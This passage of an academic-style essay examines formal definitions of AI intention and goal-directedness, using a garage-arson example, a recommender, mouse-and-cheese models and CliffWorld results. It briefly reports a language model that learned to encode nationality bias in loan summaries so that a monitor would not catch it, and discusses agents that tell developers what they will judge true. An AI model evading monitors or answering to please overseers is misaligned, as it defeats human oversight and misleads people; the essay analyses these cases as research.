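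The graph supports the same conclusion, because the only arrow into U comes from D, so no ordinary outcome lies on a path from the decision to utility. At most, Bob intends his own act. He does under Ward and colleagues' definition, because if we guarantee the burning itself, a policy of not burning also yields 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's notation does not handle this case clearly, since it would require setting the action to "do not burn" and "burn" at once. But by their separate definition of an intended action, Bob intends to burn the garage.

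The same construction clears the manipulative recommender of intending to get users hooked. With watch time as its utility, showing everyone addictive content tied with three other policies. With action-matching utility, it is the only optimal policy, with an expected utility of 1. The four policies that show addictive content to only one kind of user have an expected utility of ½, and the other four have 0. Guaranteeing that users watch does not change any of these values, so the system does not even intend them to watch. An assessor could use action-matching utility to clear any system of intending anything beyond its own acts, although the utility function would have to contain a full copy of the policy.

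When the agent takes many actions in sequence, it still does not intend to reach any of the later states, but this is harder to show from the graph. An early action affects later states, and the reward in Proposition 3 depends on the state as well as the action, so there are paths from the agent's decision through later states to its reward. A reference policy and the agent's own policy pass through the same states until the first step at which the reference policy takes an action that the agent's policy would not, so guaranteeing the states up to that step changes nothing. The differing action then lowers the total reward by 1, and since no reward is positive, no guarantee about later states can make up the loss.

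### Outcome-matching utility

An assessor can make Bob intend a particular effect by building the utility function around it. The assessor chooses a variable, works out what value it takes under Bob's policy, and sets utility to 1 if the variable takes that value and 0 otherwise. Choosing the car gives a utility of 1 when the car is destroyed, which is how we described Bob's spiteful double, and choosing the money gives the greedy Bob.

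This also works for things an agent refrains from doing. If Bob leaves the garage alone, Alice's car survives. Under a utility function that is 1 when the car survives and 0 otherwise, leaving the garage alone is uniquely optimal and Bob intends to spare the car. Anyone who walks past a parked car without damaging it could be credited with a similar intention.

For the recommender, let K be 1 if the user gets hooked, which happens when the content is addictive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the manipulative system's only reference policy is the helpful one. When utility depended on watch time, the two policies tied, so this comparison yielded no intended outcome. But if utility equals K, the manipulative policy has expected utility 1 and the helpful policy has 0. The helpful policy matches it only if both kinds of user are guaranteed to get hooked, so the manipulative system intends to hook both.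 If utility equals 1 − K instead, the helpful system intends to keep its users from getting hooked. These results depend only on the policies, so they hold even if both systems are lookup tables.

Sometimes utility has to depend on the setting as well as on the outcome. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who signals to enemy submarines and wants to lead them into a minefield. Suppose the minefield is equally likely to lie to the east or the west and the submarines go wherever the spy directs them. They go east half the time under the spy's policy, and also under a policy that always directs them away from the mines. If utility depends only on which way they go, the two policies have the same expected utility, and the spy intends nothing. The assessor needs a utility function that is 1 when the submarines go where the minefield is. In a SCIM, this requires an arrow from the minefield's location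 to U. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's utility functions depend on all the variables in the model except its random inputs, so the modeller may have to add a variable that records the relevant input.

Ward and colleagues use a related construction to prove that an outcome can be intended in any graph with a path from the decision through that outcome to utility. They make each variable on the path take its highest value when the variable before it is at its highest, and its lowest value when that variable is at its lowest. The agent chooses the highest value and every reference policy chooses the lowest, so utility depends entirely on the chosen outcome. Their proof relies on being able to choose how the world works, whereas outcome-matching utility changes only what the agent values.

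### Five readings of one fire

The garage model is small enough that we can compare these utility functions directly. In the table, the columns with guarantees show what Bob would get if he did not burn the garage but the outcome occurred anyway.

| Utility | Burn | Do not burn | Money guaranteed | Car's loss guaranteed | Both guaranteed | Bob intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | To get the money |
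| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | To destroy the car |
| I + C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Both |
| D (action-matching) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| I − ½C | ½ | 0 | 1 | −½ | ½ | To get the money |

In every row, burning is uniquely optimal and the two definitions agree. But the verdicts differ between rows, covering all four combinations of intending or not intending the two outcomes. These verdicts follow from the published definitions, although neither paper derives them.

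With utility I + C, neither guarantee alone would make Bob give up the fire, so he intends both outcomes together, as Louis did with his two victims. With I − ½C, he regrets losing the car but thinks the money is worth it. Under the definitions, the car's destruction is then a side effect, as it is for the Bob who doesn't care about the car.

More generally, Bob's utility can have the form αI + βC, where α and β are the weights he gives to the money and to the car's destruction. Burning yields α + β and not burning yields 0, so burning is uniquely optimal whenever α + β is positive. Under the test for intention, Bob intends to get the money exactly when α is positive and to destroy the car exactly when β is positive. Because his behaviour depends only on the sum of the weights, if he burns the garage we can rule out that both are negative, but we cannot tell which is positive, and therefore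 what he intends.

### Which outcomes an assessor can make intended

The constructions suggest a general rule. Keep the causal model, the agent's policy and the reference policies fixed, but let the assessor choose any utility function, including one that depends on the setting. Then, under Ward and colleagues' definition:

*Some utility function makes the agent intend an outcome in setting e if and only if e has positive probability and some reference policy would have changed that outcome in e.*

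An assessor can make an outcome count as intended exactly when it is difference-making in a setting that could occur. In cases with back-up causes, changes that appear only when other outcomes are held fixed also count. This rule follows from the published definition, but the paper does not state it as a theorem. Each direction has a short proof.

Suppose first that some reference policy π′ would have given the variable Y a different value in setting e than the agent's policy π does. Let utility be 0 if e occurs and Y differs from its value under π, and 1 otherwise. Then π has expected utility 1, the highest possible, and π′ has 1 − Pr(e). Guaranteeing Y's value under π in e raises the expected utility of π′ to 1. The only smaller guarantee is none at all, which leaves it below 1. So all the conditions of Definition 6 hold, and the agent intentionally causes Y's outcome in e.

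The other direction is the argument behind Ward and colleagues' Theorem 7. Minimality excludes e if no reference policy would have changed Y in e, even with other outcomes held fixed. It also excludes e if e has probability zero, because what happens in e then doesn't affect expected utility. This half of the proof doesn't depend on the utility function, so it holds for every choice of utility.

In the example of the insurer that pays nine claims in ten, some utility function makes Bob intend the payment in the setting where the insurer would pay. In the setting where it would refuse, no utility function makes him intend to go without the money, even one that places a high value on being refused. His fire destroys Alice's car in both settings, so an assessor can choose a utility function under which he intends that outcome in either one.

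So if the assessor can choose the utility function freely, they can make any side effect count as intended, and there is no fixed line between the two. The line between what the agent's decision affects and what it doesn't remains, as long as the assessor cannot also choose what the agent believes.

The reference policies matter for the same reason. If we compare the man who kept his new shoes clean only with someone who does nothing, the shoes stay clean in both cases, so he can't count as intending to keep them clean under any utility function.

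### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version

Outcome-matching needs an adjustment under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because that definition requires the agent's action to be better than every action in the reference set. Suppose Bob could also hire a truck to crush Alice's car. With U = C, burning the garage and hiring the truck both give Bob a utility of 1. Bob then intends nothing by burning the garage, because doing so is no better than hiring the truck.

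The assessor can fix this by adding a penalty for any reference action that would leave the chosen outcome unchanged. Here the penalty is 1 if Bob hires the truck.

| Bob's action | Car destroyed? | U = C | With the penalty | With the penalty and the car's loss guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn the garage | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hire the truck | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |

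Burning the garage is now better than both alternatives. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would be just as good, so Bob intends to affect the car. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow this kind of penalty because their utility functions can depend on the action itself.

The same method works whenever some reference action would change the variable in a setting the agent considers possible. If no reference action would change it, even with other variables held fixed, guaranteeing the variable adds nothing, so minimality excludes it. The rule for intending to affect a variable is therefore the same as before, except that it applies to the variable as a whole.

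Their additional definition, of intending to bring about a particular value, covers slightly more cases because it picks out the possible value with the highest utility. An assessor can make a chosen value the best one by giving extra weight to the settings in which it occurs, even if the agent has no influence over those settings. This is how the recommender came to intend that its users fall asleep. No utility function can produce that result under Ward and colleagues' definition.

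Ward and colleagues' definition may also need a similar penalty, depending on how we read it. The proof above compares the agent's policy with the same reference policy throughout. Definition 6 is unclear about whether this is allowed or whether the minimality condition must hold for every reference policy. If it must hold for every reference policy, a tie with any of them would again prevent the agent from intending anything.

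### Outcomes in a single causal chain

The rule applies to outcomes one at a time, and an assessor cannot always combine them into a single intention. This was possible in the garage example because the money and the car are separate effects of the fire. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's student, guaranteeing good grades also guarantees the job, so a set containing both is not minimal under any utility function.

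The student may still intend each outcome separately. Suppose the grades are worth g to her, the job is worth j, and the effort of studying has disutility c, with g + j greater than c so that she prefers to study. Studying yields g + j − c. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get g + j without studying, so she always intends the grades. If only the job were guaranteed, she would get j without studying. That is at least as good as studying only if g is no greater than c, so she intends the job only if the grades alone would not be worth more than the effort.

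In the original example, g is 10 and c is 1, so she does not intend to get the job. If the grades were worth only 0.5 to her, she would intend to get both. An assessor who wants to conclude that she intends to get the job can choose a utility function that gives little weight to the grades. But she does not intend to get the job under any utility function of this form in which the grades alone are worth more than the effort of studying, even if the job is worth a thousand times more.

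### Making a difference and being to blame

When the assessor chooses the utility function freely, intention comes close to another concept in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper. Their degree of blameworthiness starts from how much more likely an action a makes an outcome φ than an alternative a′ would:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

They reduce this number if the alternative would have cost the agent more, then take the highest result over all the alternatives. The agent's utility affects the result only through the adjustment for cost.

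If δ is positive, φ occurs with a but not with a′ in at least one possible setting. By the rule above, an assessor can then find a utility function under which the agent intends φ, as long as a′ is in the reference set. In the trolley problem, if utility is 1 when the man on the side track dies and 0 otherwise, the agent who pulls the lever intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can call the death unintended only because they assume that the agent prefers fewer deaths.

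They noticed a similar difficulty with blameworthiness. If a man does nothing and Tom lives, the man's degree of blameworthiness for Tom's survival is 1, because he could have shot Tom. Since it seems strange to praise someone for this, they measure praise against a default action, usually doing nothing, and give none for outcomes the agent did not intend. But if we can choose any utility function and the reference set includes shooting Tom, we can choose one under which the man intends Tom's survival. Only the comparison with the default action then rules out praising him for it.

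The two concepts do not fully coincide. A gambler who calls heads on a fair coin is no more likely to win than if he had called tails, so δ is zero. But if the coin lands heads, he would have lost by calling tails. A utility function that counts only what happens when the coin lands heads makes calling heads uniquely optimal, and under Ward and colleagues' definition the gambler then intentionally causes his win.

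## Does this show that the definitions are empty?

If an assessor may choose the utility function, they can make Bob intend to get the money, to destroy the car, both or neither. This suggests an objection to the definitions themselves:

(1) Every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some utility function.

(2) Given a suitable utility function, the definitions imply that the system intends a chosen outcome.

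(3) Nothing restricts which utility function an assessor may supply.

(4) So an assessor can attribute any intention to any system.

### What the first two premises establish

The first premise is true, apart from ties between policies that differ only after observations of probability zero. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better we can predict its behaviour if we assume it is maximizing a given utility function than if we guess at random. A mouse that can turn left or right and always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that does so four times in five scores 0.19. They point out a result similar to the first premise, that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility may depend on the system's own actions.

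By this measure, Bob's fire scores 0.69 under action-matching utility. It gets the same score if his utility depends only on the money or only on the car, so one cannot tell from a high score what he intended.

The second premise is true for many outcomes, but its easiest proof uses outcome-matching utility, while the easiest proof of the first premise uses action-matching utility.

Adding the two kinds of utility together may not work. Suppose Bob gets 1 for the money and an extra 0.1 for the act of burning. Burning then yields 1.1, while not burning yields only 1 even if he is guaranteed the money. Under both definitions, he no longer intends to get the money. This is odd, because he likes fires only a little and money a lot, and it happens for the same reason that the student does not count as intending to get the job. A separate variable for Bob's enjoyment of the fire would solve the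 problem, as the sense of accomplishment did for the student.

The conclusion is also too strong, because under Ward and colleagues' definition no utility function makes the recommender intend that a user fall asleep. Some systems have no intentions at all under the definitions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), for example, describes an imaginary stone that craves cheese but cannot move. The stone has only one option, so there is no reference policy to compare its behavior with.

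But the modeller decides what the options are. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. If the model includes only what the broken device can do, the device has one option and intends nothing. If the model also includes the settings of a working thermostat, then under some utility function the broken one intends to keep the room at 20°.

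The objection therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that an assessor can use the definitions to classify any outcome a system's choice affects as intended, which still gives the assessor far too much freedom.

### Three meanings of "intends"

The third premise is true of the formulas, which take a utility function as given and include no test of whether it is the right one. But the same is true of the inputs to many useful definitions. Average speed is distance divided by time, and if we could choose the distance freely, a parked car could have any speed we liked. The definition of speed is not empty, because the distance has to be the one the car actually travelled.

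Saying that a system intends an outcome can mean that it does so under a utility function we have stated, under at least one utility function for which its policy is optimal, or under the utility function it actually has. The garage example shows how much the choice among these meanings affects whether we count the outcome as intended.

| Utility function | Does Bob intend to get the money? | Does he intend to destroy the car? |
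|---|---|---|
| Stated as U = I | Yes | No |
| Stated as U = C | No | Yes |
| Some function that makes burning optimal | Yes | Yes |
| Every function that makes burning optimal | No | No |
| Bob's own | Depends on what he wants | Depends on what he wants |

Of the three meanings, only "some utility function or other" is trivial. Under that meaning, every outcome that Bob's choice affects counts as intended. Requiring the outcome to be intended under every utility function that fits doesn't solve the problem, because action-matching utility always fits and never makes any outcome intended beyond the act itself. Bob would then intend neither the money nor the loss of the car.

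Attributions of intent relative to a stated utility function are not trivial, because they can be false. For example, if the recommender's utility is watch time, it does not intend its users to fall asleep. Such attributions are useful when we know the system's utility function. Some programs list their options, calculate the utility of each with a function in their code, and pick the best. For these programs, the function in the code is the real utility function.

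In both founding papers, the utility function is the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call intention "very much model dependent", but the utility function in their model represents the agent's own preferences. Ward and colleagues likewise treat intentions as depending on the agent's desires and beliefs. An assessor who gives Bob the utility function of his spiteful double has therefore worked out the double's intentions and is wrong about Bob's.

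When judging blameworthiness, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the assessor plug in whatever probabilities seem most appropriate, since we often hold people to a standard they failed to meet. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about patients with heart conditions. He sincerely thinks that the drug is safe, but they would judge him by the probability of harm that he should have had in mind. When they discuss intention, however, as in the case of Louis and his uncle, they rely on what the agent actually believed.

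### Where a trained network's utility function could come from

The objector can reasonably reply that no instrument measures a trained network's utility function the way an odometer measures how far a car has travelled. The definitions imply nothing about what the network intends until someone supplies a utility function, and people who disagree about the network's intentions will usually disagree about which function to supply.

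Smith and colleagues discuss a case that shows the difficulty. Other researchers trained a language model to summarize loan applications, which a second copy of the model then approved or rejected. Training rewarded the summarizing model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model was planning to hide something or had just acquired a reflex.

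Suppose we use the training reward as the model's utility function and compare its policy with one that mentions nationality openly and is otherwise just as successful. If the monitor were certain to stay silent, the open policy would be just as good, so the model intends to keep the monitor silent. If we use action-matching utility instead, the model intends nothing beyond the words it writes. Definition 6 gives a clear answer for each utility function, but to choose between them we first have to decide whether the model wanted to avoid the penalty.

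Some researchers would use the training reward. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Under this definition, an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes that its action might cause the result, and acts because of that belief. The paper suggests that an agent trained by reinforcement learning could be said to desire whatever its reward function directly rewards, though it concedes that attributing beliefs to the agent may be a stretch. This would give every such agent a utility function. But a system may not be trying to achieve what it was trained to do well at, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

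Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the gap more precise with a theorem about honesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they consider an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers cannot observe whether the sun was shining, so they cannot directly check its answers about sunshine. One possible agent reports its best guess, while another gives the answer it predicts the developers would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. Both agents are compatible with the same training reward, so we cannot tell from the reward whether a system is trying to inform people or to satisfy them.

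Another possible source of the utility function is the instruction that a system receives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that was told to reach a goal square in a grid. Some grids had two equally short routes, one of which passed a key that had no use. The model picked up the key in about two thirds of the runs. If utility depends only on reaching the goal, the two routes are equally good, so the utility function doesn't explain this preference. If the assessor adds a small value for the key, the model counts as intending to pick it up. The instruction doesn't specify whether the key was a distraction or a second goal.

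Arghal and colleagues could also use the network's internal activity to decode some of the model's upcoming moves and a rough map of the grid, including the approximate location of the goal. This kind of evidence may eventually help identify what a system wants. But a system can represent where something is without wanting it, so the map alone doesn't establish the model's utility function.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids the question by assessing intent at the level of design. It treats an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. Design documents may well provide evidence of this, but they show what the developers intended. The paper also describes the underlying definition of intent as "behavioral rather than mentalistic". This is only partly right, because the definition depends on whether another policy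 would be just as good for the agent, and behaviour alone does not determine that.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not "have" complete probability measures and utility functions, and that constructing them takes considerable computational effort. The definitions can often still be applied, because many verdicts require much less. In the garage example, the signs of Bob's two weights were enough.

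The objector is right that the definitions alone are not enough to determine what a trained network intends. But they are not empty, because they reduce a vague question about intention to a narrower one about preferences, and they rule out some answers whatever the preferences are.

### The same objection to agency and goal-directedness

There seems to be no published exchange between Ward and colleagues and a critic about this objection. Researchers have mostly discussed the objection in connection with agency and goal-directedness.

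Abel and colleagues argue that any system with outputs can be interpreted as pursuing a goal. We could say that a rock's goal is to roll down a hill, or to convince everyone who sees it that it is a rock. They also cite the old result that a reward function of zero is consistent with any behaviour. They conclude that we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that whether a system counts as an agent depends on which principle we choose. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise hold that measures of goal-directedness reflect only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

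The examples show that we need a further principle, but not that all principles are equally good. Abel and colleagues leave open which ones are defensible. For intention, the result about zero reward is the least worrying part of the argument, because a constant utility function yields no intended outcomes.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that a goal may be hard to find in raw weights, but it is weak evidence about large networks, where researchers usually study internal activity rather than weights.

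MacDermott and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Ward and colleagues' paper, come closest to answering the objection. When they do not know a system's utility function, they consider a class of functions and take the highest goal-directedness score that any of them gives. This amounts to asking whether the system is pursuing any function in the class, so the result depends on which functions the class includes. In a footnote, they say that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid idiosyncratic utility functions that "overfit" a policy. The term comes from statistics, where a curve that passes through every data point may be useless for predicting new ones. The two methods they mention are leaving the system's actions out of the utility function and penalizing complex utility functions.

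### What a remedy has to do

A remedy must first exclude constant utility functions and those fitted to the policy. One way to check the remedy is to ask whether some possible policies are optimal for none of the remaining functions. If every policy, even an arbitrary lookup table, is still optimal for at least one of them, then we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it maximizes one.

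The remedy must also do something harder, which is to separate intended effects from side effects. U = I and U = C are equally simple, neither mentions the act of burning, and each could be a real person's utility function. Excluding action-matching utility removes an artificial description of Bob, but if the rule allows both of these functions, we still don't know whether he wanted the money or the car. If it excludes both, Bob has no reason for the fire.

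Finally, a remedy must not presuppose the answer. An assessor can clear Bob of intending to destroy the car by drawing a graph with no arrow from the car's destruction to his utility, but someone who suspects a grudge will reject the graph for omitting that arrow. People who disagree about Bob should be able to accept the test before they know its result, and the result should be capable of proving either side wrong. For example, they could agree to find out whether Bob would still have lit the fire if his insurance had lapsed.

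## Restricting what the utility function may depend on

To stop assessors from fitting a utility function to a policy, we can agree in advance which variables utility may depend on and exclude the system's own actions. In a SCIM, this means fixing the arrows into U before anyone looks at the behaviour. The assessor can still choose any function of the allowed variables. Fixing the equation for U as well would remove that choice, but we could do this only if we already knew what the system valued.

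### Four policies for a mouse

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then moves left or right. Suppose its utility may depend only on whether it gets the cheese, with value a for getting it and b for missing it. The mouse has four deterministic policies.

| Policy | How often the mouse gets the cheese | Expected utility |
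|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | Always | a |
| Away from the cheese | Never | b |
| Always left | Half the time | (a + b)/2 |
| Always right | Half the time | (a + b)/2 |

Going towards the cheese is uniquely optimal if a is greater than b, and going away from it is uniquely optimal if b is greater. Always going left is never uniquely optimal, because its expected utility is the average of a and b. It is optimal only if a and b are equal, in which case every other policy is optimal too. Under this restriction, therefore, no preference about getting cheese explains why a mouse always goes left.

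This changes if utility may also depend on where the cheese was. An assessor can then give the mouse 1 for getting cheese on the left, 1 for missing cheese on the right, and 0 otherwise. Always going left yields 1, always going right yields 0, and the other two policies yield ½. Where the cheese was and whether the mouse got it together determine which way the mouse went, so this function is equivalent to an action-matching utility function. Similar functions work for the other policies, so each of the four is again uniquely optimal for some utility function.

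We might let the utility function depend only on variables that the decision can affect. MacDermott and colleagues do not require this, because some agents receive an instruction as an input, and we cannot identify such an agent's aim without considering the instruction. The spy who wanted to lead submarines into a minefield raises the same problem, since his aim depends on where the minefield is. The modeller can sometimes avoid this problem by adding a variable for the combined result, such as whether a submarine hits a mine, and letting utility depend only on that variable.

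### What the restriction does to Bob's intentions

Suppose everyone agrees that Bob's utility may depend on the insurance money and on Alice's car, but not on the act of burning. This rules out U = D, under which he intended neither outcome.

More generally, under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent whose policy is better than some reference policy must now intend at least one outcome besides its own act. If we guaranteed every outcome that utility depends on, the reference policy would be just as good. Some smallest set of guarantees is therefore enough to make it as good, and that set cannot be empty, because the reference policy is worse without any guarantees.

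But each of Bob's policies is still uniquely optimal for some permitted function, burning the garage for U = I and leaving it alone for U = 1 − I. The functions I, C and I + C are all still permitted, so he may have intended to get the money, to destroy the car, or both.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, can be limited to a fixed list of variables in the same way. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it will do. For a given utility function, the calculation has four steps:

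1. List the levels of expected utility that the system could achieve.
2. For each level, find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible.
3. Measure how well each of these policies predicts the system's decisions, using the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the decision the system made.
4. Take the best result and subtract the result of pure guessing.

In symbols, for a single decision with n options,

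MEG = max E[log π′(D | observation) − log(1/n)]

where π′ ranges over the policies from step 2 and the average is over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For the mouse, each policy from step 2 goes towards the cheese with some probability p. If the mouse reaches the cheese four times in five, the best prediction is p = 0.8, which gives 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. If the mouse always reaches the cheese, p = 1 predicts it perfectly and the score is 0.69. A mouse that always goes left reaches the cheese half the time, so the best prediction is p = ½, which is the same as guessing, and the score is 0.

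Rescaling a utility function or adding a constant to it does not change the score. So if we do not know what the mouse wants, we need to try only three functions of the cheese: the mouse likes getting it, dislikes getting it, or doesn't care. The table gives the highest score for each list of variables. MacDermott and colleagues give the scores of 0.69 and 0.19 for the cheese, and the others follow from their definition.

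| Policy | Getting the cheese | The mouse's own move | Getting the cheese and where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Towards it four times in five | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The middle column may be surprising, but a mouse that follows the cheese goes left half the time and right half the time, so a preference for one direction doesn't help to predict it. A deterministic policy is therefore certain to get the maximum score on its own actions only if utility is also allowed to depend on what the system observed.

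### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

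They scored each policy twice, first with respect to this reward and then with respect to any function of the agent's position that a small neural network could learn. Neither the reward nor these functions could depend on the agent's moves. The scores can be much higher than 0.69 because every move adds to the total.

In the first experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but replaced a fraction of its moves with random ones.

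| Fraction of random moves | Score for the task's reward | Best score found for a function of position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, which is what a measure of goal-directedness should do.

The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

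| Goal squares | Score for the task's reward | Best score found for a function of position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first score mostly falls as the goal grows, because more policies reach a large goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The second score hardly changes. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour also fits a utility function that rewards only those squares, and fewer policies would do well on that function. With one goal square, the search found a lower score than the task's own reward achieves, even though that reward is also a function of position. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the search result as a lower bound.

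These results are encouraging for measuring how goal-directed an agent is, but less so for working out what it intends. When one move in ten was random, another function of position scored more than ten times as high as the reward from which the researchers had derived the policy. With four goal squares, the best-fitting function implies that the agent wants to reach the nearest ones in particular, although the actual reward is the same for all four. An assessor who picks the highest-scoring permitted utility function may therefore pick the wrong one, even in a small grid where the right one is among those permitted.

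### Variables that record the action

MacDermott and colleagues point out that we would learn little by scoring a language model on the text it outputs, since that text is its action. Suppose utility depends instead on what appears on the user's screen. The screen shows both the prompt and the reply, so an assessor can choose a utility function that equals 1 when the reply is the one the model's policy gives to that prompt, and 0 otherwise. Every deterministic policy is then uniquely optimal for some utility function again, apart from the usual ties. The same is true if utility depends on a log file, even one that loses one entry in ten at random. The model's own policy would then have an expected utility of 0.9, and any policy that gave different replies would have a lower one.

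A rule against all such records would exclude too much. In the garage model I = D, so the insurance payment is a perfect record of whether Bob burned the garage, and the wreck of Alice's car is another. If we excluded every variable that reveals his action, we would lose both outcomes we wanted to ask about. Nothing in the graph distinguishes a log entry from an insurance payment, so someone has to judge which of them an agent could plausibly care about.

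Using a record does commit the assessor to a claim that other people can dispute. Under a utility function that depends on the screen, the model intended certain words to appear there, whereas under action-matching utility it intended nothing beyond its own words. But few people would dispute this claim about a chatbot, and the assessor could still conclude that it did not intend the user to believe those words.

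A very detailed outcome variable can also record what happened. Suppose the cheese on the left is always cheddar, the cheese on the right is always blue, and the outcome variable has three values: cheddar, blue or nothing. If the mouse gets utility 1 from cheddar, 0 from nothing and −1 from blue cheese, then always going left has an expected utility of ½, going towards the cheese or away from it has 0, and always going right has −½. "Always left" is uniquely optimal, although utility doesn't depend directly on the mouse's move or the position of the cheese. Each of the other three policies is also uniquely optimal for some choice of utilities for the three outcomes.

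In this case, though, it may be right to include the detail. A mouse that hates blue cheese would always go left, but it would score 0 if we recorded only whether it got any cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, and that a low score may only mean we measured the wrong variable.

Rajcic and Søgaard consider this a fundamental problem. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. No policy does better than any other if we record only that the mouse fell in, but "always left" becomes uniquely optimal again if we record which side it fell in from. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the choice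 of variables affects the answer, but people who agree on the variables will get the same answer. They will all find, for example, that a mouse that always goes left scores 0 on getting cheese.

### Rewards that cannot depend on the past

For agents that act repeatedly, leaving out actions usually means that the reward may depend only on the state. In the two-state system from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the agent chooses its next state at every step. If one state has a higher reward, the agent should go there and stay. If the rewards are equal, all policies tie. Always switching states therefore cannot be uniquely optimal for a reward that depends only on the state. It can be if the reward may depend on the action, or on two successive states, since these reveal the action.

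*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) argues for such restrictions in general, on the grounds that narrowing what a reward may depend on can only reduce the ambiguity about which reward is correct. The size of the reduction depends on the environment.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies a different restriction, to Markov rewards, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. The paper proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of the paths an agent might take.

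One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies only if it consists of every policy that picks from a fixed list of acceptable actions in each state. The four grid policies don't meet this condition. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are both acceptable everywhere, so a policy that zigzags between them is optimal too.

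Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. A suitable reward existed less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

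These limits mostly concern sets and rankings of policies, so they do not answer the objection that every policy maximizes something. A Markov reward can still depend on the action, so every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some reward, unless it differs from another policy only in states that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) adds that the limits apply only to rewards defined on the same states as the environment. If we add the agent's last direction to the state, for example, the state records the agent's action, and a reward can penalize every change of direction.

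Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. Requiring one utility function to fit a system's behaviour in many environments can therefore exclude functions that would be allowed if we only listed the variables the function may depend on.

### Choosing the variables

For a trained system, the list should include the reward its designers used, such as watch time for a recommender. It should also include things that correlated with the reward during training, because the system may have learned to pursue one of those instead, as the CoinRun agent did.

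The instruction in a prompt is another candidate. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave language models goals such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, when the models could measure the blocks only with some error. Unlike MEG, their score separates what a model is trying to do from what it is able to do:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

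If random choices gave a tower of 15 cm, for example, and the model built one of 16 cm when it was capable of 17 cm, it would score ½. To estimate what a model was capable of, they tested each part of the task separately. They asked it only to estimate the height of a block, recorded its errors, then simulated an agent that made errors of that size but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

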